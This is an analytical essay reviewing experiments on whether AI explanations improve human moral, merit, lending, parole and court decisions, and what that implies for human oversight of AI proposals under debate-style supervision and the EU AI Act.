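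Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow moral advice to escape the distress of choosing between two bad outcomes. On this account, people accept any recommendation that relieves them of the choice and find a justification afterwards. As evidence, the researchers cite how people who had followed the advice rated their advisor's moral authority and the advice's plausibility, each from 0 to 6. When the advice came with an argument, followers of ChatGPT gave their advisor less authority than followers of the moral advisor did (2.79 against 3.19), but found the identical advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The pattern was the same without an argument (2.29 against 2.83 for authority, 3.49 against 3.13 for plausibility). The researchers infer that people who could not appeal to ChatGPT's authority told themselves that its advice made sense.

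The ratings are weaker evidence than they look because random assignment makes the groups comparable as a whole, but not the people within each group who followed the advice. People who found the advice implausible may have rejected it more readily when it came from a chatbot, leaving ChatGPT with more convinced followers. Among all participants, ChatGPT's advantage in plausibility was only about 0.2 points, compared with 0.5 and 0.4 among followers. The researchers report no measure of distress or relief, so the "way out" remains a conjecture.

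Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95, versus 3.29 without one), but they were no more likely to follow it.

### Smaller dilemmas and absurd reasons

If people follow unexplained advice only to escape a terrible choice, they should care more about reasons when the choice is mild. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested mild choices in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, using everyday dilemmas, including the one about the uncle and the laptop.

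A person can defer to an advisor or weigh the reasons the advisor gives. Most people who believe a physicist about exotic states of matter are deferring, because they can't check the claim. If someone decides not to buy an expensive mountain bike because a friend points out that her route to work is flat and paved, she has weighed a reason, and it would be just as good coming from a stranger. Many philosophers think deference is fine in physics but troubling in ethics. A person who thinks it wrong to eat meat only because her priest says so may be right without understanding why, and that leaves her with little to help her answer the next moral question.

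In the main test, 663 people in Britain rated what should be done in a moral dilemma, on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one). They then asked a chatbot their own questions, received its advice to take the selfish option, and rated the dilemma again. One group got sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another got a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which kept the length similar. A third got absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

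The recommendation alone moved answers about seven points towards the selfish option. Adding sensible reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them about seven points the other way, but the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it seems good enough, and stop when something in it is obviously wrong.

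These results allow for a larger effect of reasons than the trolley experiment does. Answers moved by an average of 8.4 points in the first two groups combined, which implies a shift of about ten points with sensible reasons. That is about three points more than with the bare recommendation, with a rough 95% interval of −1 to 7, so sensible reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect.

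The chatbot's record made no detectable difference to how much its advice swayed people. In another of their experiments, with 490 people, the chatbot first gave either useful advice or nonsense, such as telling a user with lazy teammates to hold daily sessions of interpretive dance. People thought far less of the chatbot that gave nonsense, but its later advice to be selfish moved them by about 18 points, the same as the useful chatbot's. In a third experiment, advice had the same effect whether people thought it came from ChatGPT or from a philosopher with a doctorate, though they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

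### Do people supply the reasons themselves?

When advice works equally well with and without an argument, people may be thinking of the reasons on their own rather than ignoring them. Someone told that it is right to push the stranger doesn't need to be reminded of the five people on the track. Similarly, in the laptop dilemma, the recommendation without an argument still restated both prices, so an argument that mentions the extra $100 adds little.

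If this is what happens, the recommendation prompts the person to look for reasons to support it, and she is persuaded by what she finds. She has weighed a reason, even though the advisor never gave one. But she has looked only for reasons in favor, so she would probably have found equally good support for the opposite advice.

The plausibility ratings fit this account. People who followed ChatGPT's unexplained advice rated its plausibility 3.49 out of 6, above the midpoint, so they must have found grounds for it elsewhere. But they rated it after making their judgments, so the ratings cannot show whether they thought of these grounds before deciding or made them up later.

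Some of the results from Landes and colleagues count against the account. Participants said the well-argued advice raised more considerations they had not thought of than the bare recommendation did, but it did not measurably sway them more. Their reaction to the absurd reasons shows that they read what the chatbot wrote and could use it to reject the advice. So reasons do have an effect, but they may help people spot obvious faults more than they persuade.

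A better test would use dilemmas in which the strongest reason is hard to guess. Someone asking whether to lend money to her brother may not have considered how her sister, whom she once refused a loan, would feel. If the advice were only "don't", she would have to guess why, whereas an argument would give her a reason she may not have considered. Researchers could also ask people to list their reasons before and after a bare recommendation, to see whether the advice changed what came to mind. Neither Krügel and colleagues nor Landes and colleagues did this.

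### An experiment in which reasons added influence

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted a classic conformity experiment in which actors all give the same odd answer before the real participant speaks. Participants in Russia rated how acceptable an action was in 18 moral dilemmas, many of them like the trolley problem. Before rating 12 of these, they heard answers that went against common moral opinion. One group heard them from six actors on a video call, another from what seemed to be an AI, and a third from the same AI with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. The AI was really a researcher playing recordings of a robotic voice.

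The researchers scored each person's average distance from a set of reference answers, so a lower score means more conformity. The average was 1.56 with the AI's bare answers, 1.23 when it gave reasons and 1.12 with the human majority. Reasons therefore made people conform more, with a reported difference of 0.314 between the two AI groups (p = 0.001).

The article is not entirely clear about what a low score means. The researchers explicitly equate lower scores with more conformity, but the article also says in one place that the reference answers came from a control group who judged the dilemmas without any influence. If so, a low score would mean that people had resisted the AI, and the result would be reversed. The interviews support the researchers' reading. People who heard only the AI's answers called it soulless or badly trained, while several who also heard its reasons described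 it as a guide.

People also seem to have conformed to the AI and to the human majority in different ways. Participants gave each answer aloud and then wrote it down. In the group with human actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, which means many people went along with the majority in public but kept their own view in private. With the AI, less than 3% differed, whether or not it gave reasons. This suggests that those who moved towards the AI's view sincerely agreed with it.

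The study was small, with 165 people including the control group and about 41 in each of the other groups. The researchers stress that an AI with reasons was as influential as a human majority, but they only failed to find a difference, and one could easily go undetected in groups this small. They also give no score for the control group, so the results don't show whether the AI's answers without reasons influenced anyone. The messages with reasons were also longer than those without, a difference Landes and colleagues had avoided with their restatement.

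The AI's answers were also stranger than the advice in the other experiments. When a machine repeatedly gives verdicts that most people find wrong, and doesn't say why, a listener may well decide that it is faulty. Giving a principle makes the verdict look considered. This would fit the idea that reasons matter most when people can't come up with them themselves, but it doesn't fully explain the results. Most people also think it wrong to push the stranger off the bridge, yet ChatGPT's advice to do so was highly influential even without reasons.

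### Arguments from principle

Several other studies show that moral arguments from AI change people's judgments, but they don't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the verdict. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a language model argued against each participant's judgment on two trolley dilemmas. The share who reversed their judgment was 32% when the choice was to pull a switch and 37% when it was to push someone off a footbridge. These figures alone don't show whether people changed their minds because of the arguments or simply because they were contradicted.

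Talking to an AI can shift people's general moral leanings as well as their judgment of a single case. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared people who had talked to one of two AIs with a control group. One AI followed utilitarian principles, which judge an act by its consequences, and the other followed deontological ones, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. The utilitarian AI made people's moral leanings more utilitarian by 0.67 standard deviations, and the deontological AI made them more deontological by 0.77. An argument from principle might carry over to new cases in a way that a bare verdict would not, but the experiment did not test this, because nobody in it received bare verdicts.

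People also care which moral principle the advice is based on. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people trust an AI less when it reasons in a utilitarian way. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that participants trusted an AI advisor less than a human one but still moved towards its advice, and moved further when the advice was deontological. People may be responding to the reasoning or only to the verdict, since utilitarian and deontological principles often recommend different actions.

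### Planting flaws in the reasons

The reasoning behind a moral verdict can contradict itself or rest on an invented fact, even when the verdict has no agreed answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how closely people scrutinise an AI's moral advice by testing whether they notice flaws in its reasoning. The 800 participants each saw a picture and description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its step-by-step reasons. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and planted one kind of flaw in the rest. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict from 1 to 7.

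| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Average agreement with the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Contradictions and invented details lowered agreement by 0.7 to 0.8 points, so people's acceptance of a moral verdict depended partly on the quality of the reasons. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers asked about errors before they asked about agreement, and few people who consult a chatbot are told to look for mistakes. Confident wording made participants less likely to report an error but didn't change how much they agreed with the verdict.

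Missing steps lowered agreement by only about 0.2 points, and about 60% of people did not notice them. This is a particular problem for moral advice, where an argument can mislead without containing a false sentence. A case for selling the laptop online could be accurate about the money but leave out the promise to the uncle. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common flaw in the reasoning six AI models produced without planted errors.

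### Choosing an advisor who shares one's values

People may care about an advisor's reasons when deciding whom to ask, even if the reasons have little effect on their judgment afterwards. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* reports an experiment in which 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then compared three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas. In one, someone had to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the advisors gave these answers:

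- Go to the party, because being there shows that you care. (This advisor shared both the participant's decision and values.)
- Go to the party, because it shows competence and strengthens your reputation. (This one shared only the decision.)
- Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself. (This one shared only the values.)

When participants picked the advisor they would want to consult about a similar decision, they chose the one that shared their values but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. The researchers suggest that people like to hear an alternative based on values they hold.

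A simpler explanation is that people chose an advisor who recommended the decision they already favoured, whatever the reasons given. Two of the three advisors recommended going to the party, and one recommended staying at home. If people favoured the party in 60% of cases, those choices would divide evenly between the first two advisors, at 30% each, and the third would get the other 40%. The actual results were almost exactly the same. The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so many participants may have preferred the other option.

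Comparing the two advisors who agreed on the decision isolates the effect of reasons. The difference between them was two percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.54). An advisor who shared neither the decision nor the values would have helped to distinguish between the explanations. The researchers wrote such replies but did not show them to participants.

The participants then considered new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, and could refuse all three advisors. The advisor that shared only their values lost its lead. Participants refused every advisor in 12% of cases when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. People with stronger values refused more often to consult an advisor or let one write a draft. These choices were hypothetical, and participants did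 not see what the advisors would recommend for the new tasks.

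## Do explanations help in decisions about fairness or merit?

Decisions about who should get a grant, a loan or parole depend on both values and facts that someone can check. A grant reviewer can find out whether a team has built a working water filter, but has to judge whether the idea is original enough to deserve money.

### Screening entries for a health competition

MIT Solve runs annual competitions for entrepreneurs with social aims, with up to $1 million in funding. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) used its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge to test how rationales affect judgments of merit. The 228 screeners decided which of 48 entries were good enough for the next round. In the three conditions, they worked alone, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or saw the recommendation with a rationale.

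The screeners applied a standard list of objective and subjective criteria. Lane and colleagues define objective criteria as concerning measurable facts, such as the size of a market. Subjective criteria, such as novelty, depend on personal opinion and intuition.

GPT-4's recommendations, with or without a rationale, made screeners 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those working alone. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or a fail on objective grounds.

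Rationales therefore had the most influence where people were least able to check them. A screener can look up the size of a market, but has no document to prove that GPT-4's assessment of an idea's originality is too low.

Experts and non-experts responded alike, which seems to conflict with the evidence from medicine that expertise protects people. But Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. A sponsor may know no more about a new malaria test than any other screener.

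*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) examined what drove agreement with GPT-4 across 3,002 decisions. People agreed more when the rationale was persuasive and when it was consistent across criteria. Consistency is weak evidence that the rationale is correct, because the same model assessed every criterion. If GPT-4 is wrong about how a device works, it may rate the device lower on feasibility, cost and novelty because of that one error, and a reader could mistake this for three separate objections.

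### Did the screeners choose better entries?

The researchers measured the quality of the decisions by comparing them with the judgments of four human experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the 2026 version of the paper. A false positive was an entry that a screener passed but the panel would have rejected, and a false negative was one that a screener rejected but the panel would have advanced.

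iStart reports that in the 2026 version, GPT-4's recommendations improved decisions when they came alone, but not when they came with rationales. People who read rationales were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, which substantially increased false negatives.

Okoone also reports that, overall, people working alone reached the same verdict as GPT-4 54% of the time. People who saw its recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale, so nearly all of the average rise in agreement came from the recommendation. The rationales seem mainly to have changed which recommendations people followed, by making rejections more convincing.

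Rationales also reduced false positives, so screeners advanced fewer weak entries but rejected more good ones. Rejecting a good entry is the worse mistake in the first round of a competition, because later rounds can still remove a weak entry but nobody reconsiders a rejected one. Lane and colleagues suggest that the same caution could be useful in fraud detection, where it may be better to investigate too many cases than too few.

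Lane and colleagues use the term "productive override" for a person's correct rejection of a flawed recommendation. In the 2026 version, they conclude that rationales reduce productive overrides because people read the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

The 2024 version was more hopeful. The researchers tracked screeners' mouse movements and clicks, and found that screeners who engaged more with GPT-4's recommendations to fail an entry on objective grounds overrode them more often, particularly when the recommendations came with a rationale. They took this as a sign of closer scrutiny. When the grounds were subjective, screeners who engaged more tended to agree with GPT-4 more.

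Both findings could be true, since rationales might prompt a few people to look harder while leading many others to stop checking. The clicks are also ambiguous, because people who already doubted a recommendation had more reason to click. The 2024 finding concerns only how often people overrode GPT-4, not whether they were right to do so.

The versions also differ on whether recommendations with rationales improved decisions. In 2025, Lane and colleagues reported that people made better decisions with AI recommendations than without AI, and that adding rationales did not improve decisions further. In the 2026 version, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. Both versions have 228 evaluators, so the change probably comes from a new analysis rather than new data.

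Both versions report that rationales brought no benefit over AI-only support. It is less certain that rationales did harm overall, because a significant improvement in only one condition does not show that the two conditions differ. The rise in false negatives is more direct evidence of harm, at least for a competition meant to find unusual ideas.

The expert panel is also an imperfect standard. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of creative work is often hard to measure, even after the idea is put into practice. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators tend to be biased against original ideas and that panels develop fixed, self-reinforcing notions of what looks promising. If the four experts shared this bias, a screener who rejected a brilliant but strange idea could be scored as correct. In the 2025 version of their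 paper, Lane and colleagues found signs that rationales may lead people to reject more unconventional entries with high potential, and comparison with a panel could understate that problem.

De Freitas and colleagues recommend withholding rationales when people screen ideas. Lane and colleagues instead propose testing systems that give reasons for and against accepting an entry.

### Loan officers and an unfair penalty

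An explanation may be more useful when it shows something about the AI that the recommendation alone does not. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as loan officers and decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. An AI predicted each borrower's risk of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit.

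Under the usual measures, such an override could count as a mistake. Suppose the AI correctly predicts that a woman will default, partly on the basis of her sex, and the participant lends to her anyway. Researchers who score the decision by whether she repays would call this underreliance. But the participant may believe the prediction and still think it wrong to refuse someone a loan partly because of their sex. The participant has then made a value ruling, which is a decision to allow, refuse or amend an AI's proposal based on what matters, not only on what is true.

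The explanation gave participants a fact they could judge by their own values, without having to work out whether the borrower would repay. But such an explanation must be faithful. Fok and Weld point out that even an unfaithful explanation can help someone check an answer, which is no use to a person who objects to how the AI reached it. A fluent rationale that mentioned only income and debts could hide the penalty.

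When participants' bonuses depended on loan repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, in which people avoid information that would make a profitable choice feel wrong. The effect faded when Chan framed the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, so participants were probably not just avoiding the effort of reading. If loan officers behave the same way at work, those who gain most from an unfair recommendation will be the least likely to open an optional explanation of it.

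In a secondary experiment, explanations complemented participants' private information and made their decisions more accurate, but participants undervalued them for a different reason. Chan attributes this to a failure of contingent reasoning, or thinking through what one would do in each possible case.

In an invented example, an AI predicts that a loan applicant will default, but the loan officer knows that the applicant has just found a job. She should lend if the AI based its prediction on the applicant's unemployment, which is out of date, but refuse if it based the prediction on large debts, because the new job changes little. If both reasons are equally likely, she will be right only half the time without an explanation, whatever she decides, and every time with one. But to see in advance that an explanation would help, she has to imagine both possible explanations and how she would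 respond to each. If she thinks only that the AI has predicted a default and that its reasons won't change the prediction, she will see no point in asking for them.

The example also suggests why explanations so often fail to improve accuracy. In many experiments, such as the one on used cars, participants have no information that the AI lacks, so learning what the AI relied on doesn't tell them when to correct it.

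### Suspicion without better decisions

People may also suspect that an AI is biased without being able to tell which of its recommendations are wrong. *When Should Humans Override AI?* (McCombs School of Business) describes an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) in which some explanations highlighted gender and others highlighted information relevant to the task. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected gender bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. Maria De-Arteaga, one of the researchers, concludes that the explanations did not help people make better or fairer decisions.

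In both experiments, people overrode the AI more often when its explanation pointed to possible discrimination. The conclusions differ partly because the researchers judged the overrides by different standards. Chan looked at whether people acted on what they had learned, even when doing so reduced profit. Schoeffer and colleagues also asked whether the overrides were right, and a person can have good reason to suspect an AI in general but still override it in the wrong cases.

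To choose the right cases, people would need to know how much the AI's bias changed each recommendation. For example, an AI might add five percentage points to every woman's predicted risk of default and recommend refusing a loan to anyone whose risk is above 20%. A woman with a predicted risk of 23% would have scored 18% without the penalty, so a loan officer who objects to the penalty should lend to her. A woman with a predicted risk of 40% would still have scored 35%, so removing the penalty would not change the recommendation.

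An officer who knows the size of the penalty can tell these two applicants apart. If she knows only that the AI took gender into account, she can't, and approving more women in general would override some refusals that had nothing to do with the penalty and might leave in place others that resulted from it.

### Charts of bias in parole decisions

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a chart that showed the size and direction of an AI's supposed bias. In the study, 48 Americans without professional expertise decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates. The researchers built the profiles from real criminal records and adjusted them so that Black and White candidates, and men and women, reoffended at the same rates.

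Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation from a simulated AI, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart, in varying order. A dotted line on the chart marked the AI's overall ethnic bias in denying parole, and bars showed how much each kind of information, such as the number of previous crimes, contributed to that bias.

Daish and colleagues measured how much the accuracy of each participant's decisions differed between Black and White candidates, and between men and women.

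| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected from chance | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

(The last row is a calculation for people who are right 60% of the time whatever the candidate's race or sex.)

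Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people's decisions fairer. But the gaps would have shrunk considerably even if nobody had become fairer, because participants made more decisions with the charts than without them. Someone who makes eight decisions sees four Black and four White candidates, so one extra mistake about one group produces a gap of 25 points. With 32 decisions, each group has 16 candidates, and one extra mistake produces a gap of only about six points.

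These chance differences don't average out across participants, because the researchers recorded the size of each gap and ignored its direction. They did this so that one person's bias against Black candidates would not cancel out another's bias against White candidates. But ignoring direction means that even a perfectly fair person will usually have a gap above zero, and usually a larger one when she makes fewer decisions.

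The researchers report that their simulation before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. The simple calculation suggests a large effect, since chance alone would reduce the average gap from 27 points to 14. The gaps with charts were slightly below 14 points, so the charts may have had a small real effect. But the calculation is rough because it treats every candidate as equally hard to judge.

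Two other details cast doubt on whether the content of the charts made people fairer. The gap by sex fell about as much as the gap by race, although the charts concerned only ethnic bias. The researchers had generated the bias figures at random, so the charts contained no information about the recommendations, which were right exactly half the time. If the charts did make people fairer, it was probably by reminding them of the danger of bias, and a one-line warning might have done the same.

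Participants followed 56.6% of the AI's recommendations with the charts and 58.9% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. They rated the system harder to use with the charts, giving it 65 out of 100 compared with 73 without them. When asked how much bias a chart showed, participants answered correctly 65% of the time, and they correctly named the disadvantaged group 60% of the time.

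Daish and colleagues also report that the charts helped people deny parole to the right candidates. When participants decided alone, on average 45% of the candidates each participant turned down went on to reoffend, compared with 53% when they had recommendations and 63% when they also had the charts. The 45% figure is hard to reconcile with the accuracy scores. Half of the candidates reoffended and participants were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all the denials must have been correct. The low average may partly reflect participants who turned down only one or two candidates, since a single mistake would greatly change their percentage. Turning down so few would be less common with 32 decisions than with eight.

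Giving participants the same number of decisions in every condition would remove both problems. Until someone does that, the study is weak evidence that charts of bias reduce unfairness. We can also infer little from it about how people would use accurate charts. A loan officer who knew the true size of a penalty could correct for it, but Daish and colleagues' participants could not learn anything true about their AI.

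### The people on the receiving end

Explanations are often meant for the people a decision affects as well as those who make it. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

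Explanations raised cognitive trust, meaning confidence that the process was reliable, from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Affective trust, or emotional confidence in the process, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 when people received no explanation to 4.46 when they were told how the AI worked and 4.33 when they were told how it had reached the recommendation.

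These changes are large, but cognitive trust rose only from clear distrust to roughly neutral (the midpoint of the scale is 4). People who read an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing.

Whether their added trust was justified depends on whether they were trusting the procedure or the ruling. A true account of how an AI works can be a reason to think the procedure is sound, for example if it shows that the AI considers only evidence both sides have seen. But the same account would accompany every ruling the AI helped with, right or wrong, so it gives the losing party no reason to think the ruling against them is correct.

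An explanation of how the AI reached its recommendation could be more informative. A tenant who learns that he lost because the AI found three missed payments can check his bank statements. He then has a reason to accept the ruling if he missed the payments, or to appeal if he paid on time. A useful explanation should therefore discourage appeals against correct rulings and encourage appeals against mistaken ones. The experiment could not distinguish these effects because it varied the explanation each group received, but not whether the court had made a mistake.

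UCD Smurfit School reports that explanations built trust by making the process seem fairer. Respect was the strongest factor, accounting for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them. The estimate for respect is less certain than the rise in trust, because the researchers could control who received an explanation but not who felt respected. People who already trusted the court more may also have felt more respected.

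Courts have good reason to explain their rulings even if the explanations do not help anyone find errors. Someone who loses a case may reasonably feel that the court owes her an explanation, and the court treats her better by giving one. But a respectful court can still be wrong, and if its explanations persuade people not to appeal, they remove one of the main ways of correcting its mistakes.

Suppose that 100 people lose their cases and that 20 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, half of them appeal, whether their rulings are right or wrong, so ten wrong rulings go unchallenged. If explanations reduce the appeal rate to 40% in both groups, the courts have ten fewer appeals, but 12 wrong rulings go unchallenged. An explanation that exposed the court's mistakes could reduce the total number of appeals just as much while leading more of those 20 people to appeal. To tell these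 outcomes apart, researchers could plant a factual error in some rulings and see whether the people who received them were more likely to challenge the result.

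## What does this imply for people ruling on complex AI proposals?

Loan officers make similar decisions many times, and researchers can compare some of them with what happened later. A government that asks an AI to plan a region's water supply may rule on the AI's proposal only once. Suppose the region has repeated droughts, and the AI proposes moving water from farms to towns and a protected wetland. Whether this is a good plan depends partly on how much the river will flow and partly on how much a harvest matters compared with a town's summer supply. One natural arrangement is for the AI to explain its plan and let people allow, refuse or amend it.

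### The case for letting people rule

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe a similar approach. They think human values are too complex to write down as rules, so they propose asking people many questions about which actions are better and training AIs on the answers. They expect some disagreements to remain however long people think. When a question depends on such a disagreement, the AI could choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or let people decide.

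They also give a reason for showing people arguments. First answers often reflect bias, ignorance or lack of time, so "Do you prefer A or B in light of this argument?" may get a more accurate answer than "Do you prefer A or B?" For example, an official who doesn't know about the wetland can't consider it until someone mentions it.

Several proposed methods of supervising advanced AIs, including debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, rely on human judgment with this kind of help. In iterated amplification, people break a hard question into easier ones, and developers train an AI to give answers consistent with that breakdown. Recursive reward modelling is a variant of this idea.

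Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify both the strengths and the biases of the judge. A careful judge could follow arguments she would never have thought of, but a biased judge might reward the AI that appealed to her bias. They suspected that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, and they did not know whether people meet it.

The researchers therefore asked social scientists to run experiments in which people played the debaters, because the AIs of 2019 could not argue in ordinary language. The first experiments would use questions whose answers the researchers knew but the judge did not, since otherwise nobody could measure success. Harder questions about values would come later. The debates about short stories and COVID-19 belong to the first stage.

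### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also relies on people to catch an AI's mistakes. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an AI's output automatically or too much.

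Awareness of automation bias may not be enough. In one of the trials Sánchez reviewed, wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An official with one afternoon to read a 200-page plan will probably lean on the AI's summary, whatever warnings came with it. It is also hard to tell whether anyone has met the requirement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a lack of clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognise their own automation bias.

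Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies. With some exceptions, such as in policing and border control, nobody may act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This makes sense where each person can compare a face with a photograph, but if two officials separately approved the water plan, that would show only that both found it convincing.

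The Act also gives the people affected by a decision a right to an explanation, but it doesn't give that right to those who oversee the AI. Under *Article 86* in the European Commission's text, a person significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

Lawmakers postponed part of this in July 2026. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

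Article 86 is not among the postponed parts, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify them as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Its practical effect before then is unclear.

The water plan may fall outside both articles. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples in which AI used in water supply is high-risk when it is a safety component, such as a pressure sensor, but a system that forecasts energy demand to optimise an electricity grid is not. An AI that divides water between farms and towns looks more like the forecasting system, although the guidelines on classification are still drafts. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, expects the final version by the end of the year. Even if the water-planning AI did count as critical infrastructure, a farmer who lost water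 would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, which excludes that category.

### From reliance to rulings

The experiments give some reason to doubt that explanations would improve such rulings. The argument has five steps:

1. Explanations have helped most when people could check the recommendation or learn from feedback when to doubt the AI.
2. A complex ruling on values often allows neither. No proof settles how much a harvest matters, and the effects of a water plan may take ten years to appear.
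3. Where people could neither check nor learn, explanations usually changed little or made people accept right and wrong recommendations alike.
4. Explanations of value proposals will therefore probably raise acceptance without improving discrimination.
5. Higher acceptance of this kind improves rulings only if most of the AI's proposals are already right.

Any implication for complex proposals is an inference from other tasks. Most of the evidence comes from people who spent a few minutes on tasks involving a used car, a maze or a photograph of a skin mole. Officials ruling on a water plan would have weeks to decide, advisers to consult and complaints from farmers to consider. The most similar task is the health competition that Lane and colleagues studied, where rationales increased agreement with GPT-4's rejections when the grounds were subjective but not when they were objective.

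The fourth step is the least certain. In the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, a recommendation swayed people as much without an argument as with one, so an explanation might not increase acceptance at all. It might also help officials tell good plans from bad ones, as rationales seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones on LSAT questions, if the plan contains reasoning that officials can follow and test.

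The fifth step needs a definition of a right ruling. Irving and Askell suggest what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, which is the answer a person would give if she had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think and help avoiding her biases. They doubt that it is well defined for real people, but it at least gives meaning to the worry that an official has approved something she would reject if she understood it.

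Suppose explanations raise officials' approval rate by ten percentage points for both right and wrong plans. By the d(2p − 1) rule, officials then make eight more correct rulings in every hundred if 90% of the AI's plans are right, and two fewer if 40% are. These figures ignore amendments, which give an official more ways to be right or wrong. The government asked people to rule because it did not know how often the AI's plans were right, so it cannot tell which of these results to expect.

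The rulings would not tell it much either. If p is the share of plans that are right, and officials approve a share r of the right ones and w of the wrong ones, then

share approved = p·r + (1 − p)·w = w + p(r − w).

The last bracket is discrimination. When it is small, the approval rate hardly depends on how good the plans are. With r at 85% and w at 65%, officials approve 81% of all plans if four-fifths of them are right, and 73% if only two-fifths are. Someone who saw the 73% approval rate could easily think the AI understood the region's values well.

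A single approval is weak evidence for the same reason. If a plan has a 50% chance of being right before anyone rules on it, approval at these rates raises that chance to only about 57%. Similarly, if an AI outperforms people and its explanations improve results by inducing blind trust, Fok and Weld consider it naive to think that the person provides meaningful oversight.

### What an official could check in the water plan

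Officials can check some parts of a plan much better than others. Suppose the AI explains its proposal with this table, in which each score is the size of an effect multiplied by the weight the AI gives that effect.

| Predicted effect | Who gains or loses | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No water cuts in dry summers | 40,000 town households gain | 0.5 points per 1,000 households | +20 |
| Wetland recovers | 600 hectares improve | 1 point per 100 hectares | +6 |
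| Smaller harvests | 300 farms lose €9 million a year | 2 points per €1 million | −18 |
| Total | | | +8 |

A hydrologist could check the predicted effects by running her own model of the river and comparing the flows. An official without that training could not do this himself, but he could ask her to. Fok and Weld describe verifiability as a spectrum that depends on the person, the task and the explanation. Even the hydrologist would remain uncertain about some predictions, because future harvests also depend on the weather and crop prices.

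Local people and public records could confirm much of the second column. The water company knows how many households had their supply cut last summer, and farmers can say whether a loss of €9 million is realistic. The farmers have an interest in exaggerating the loss, so an official would want to see their accounts.

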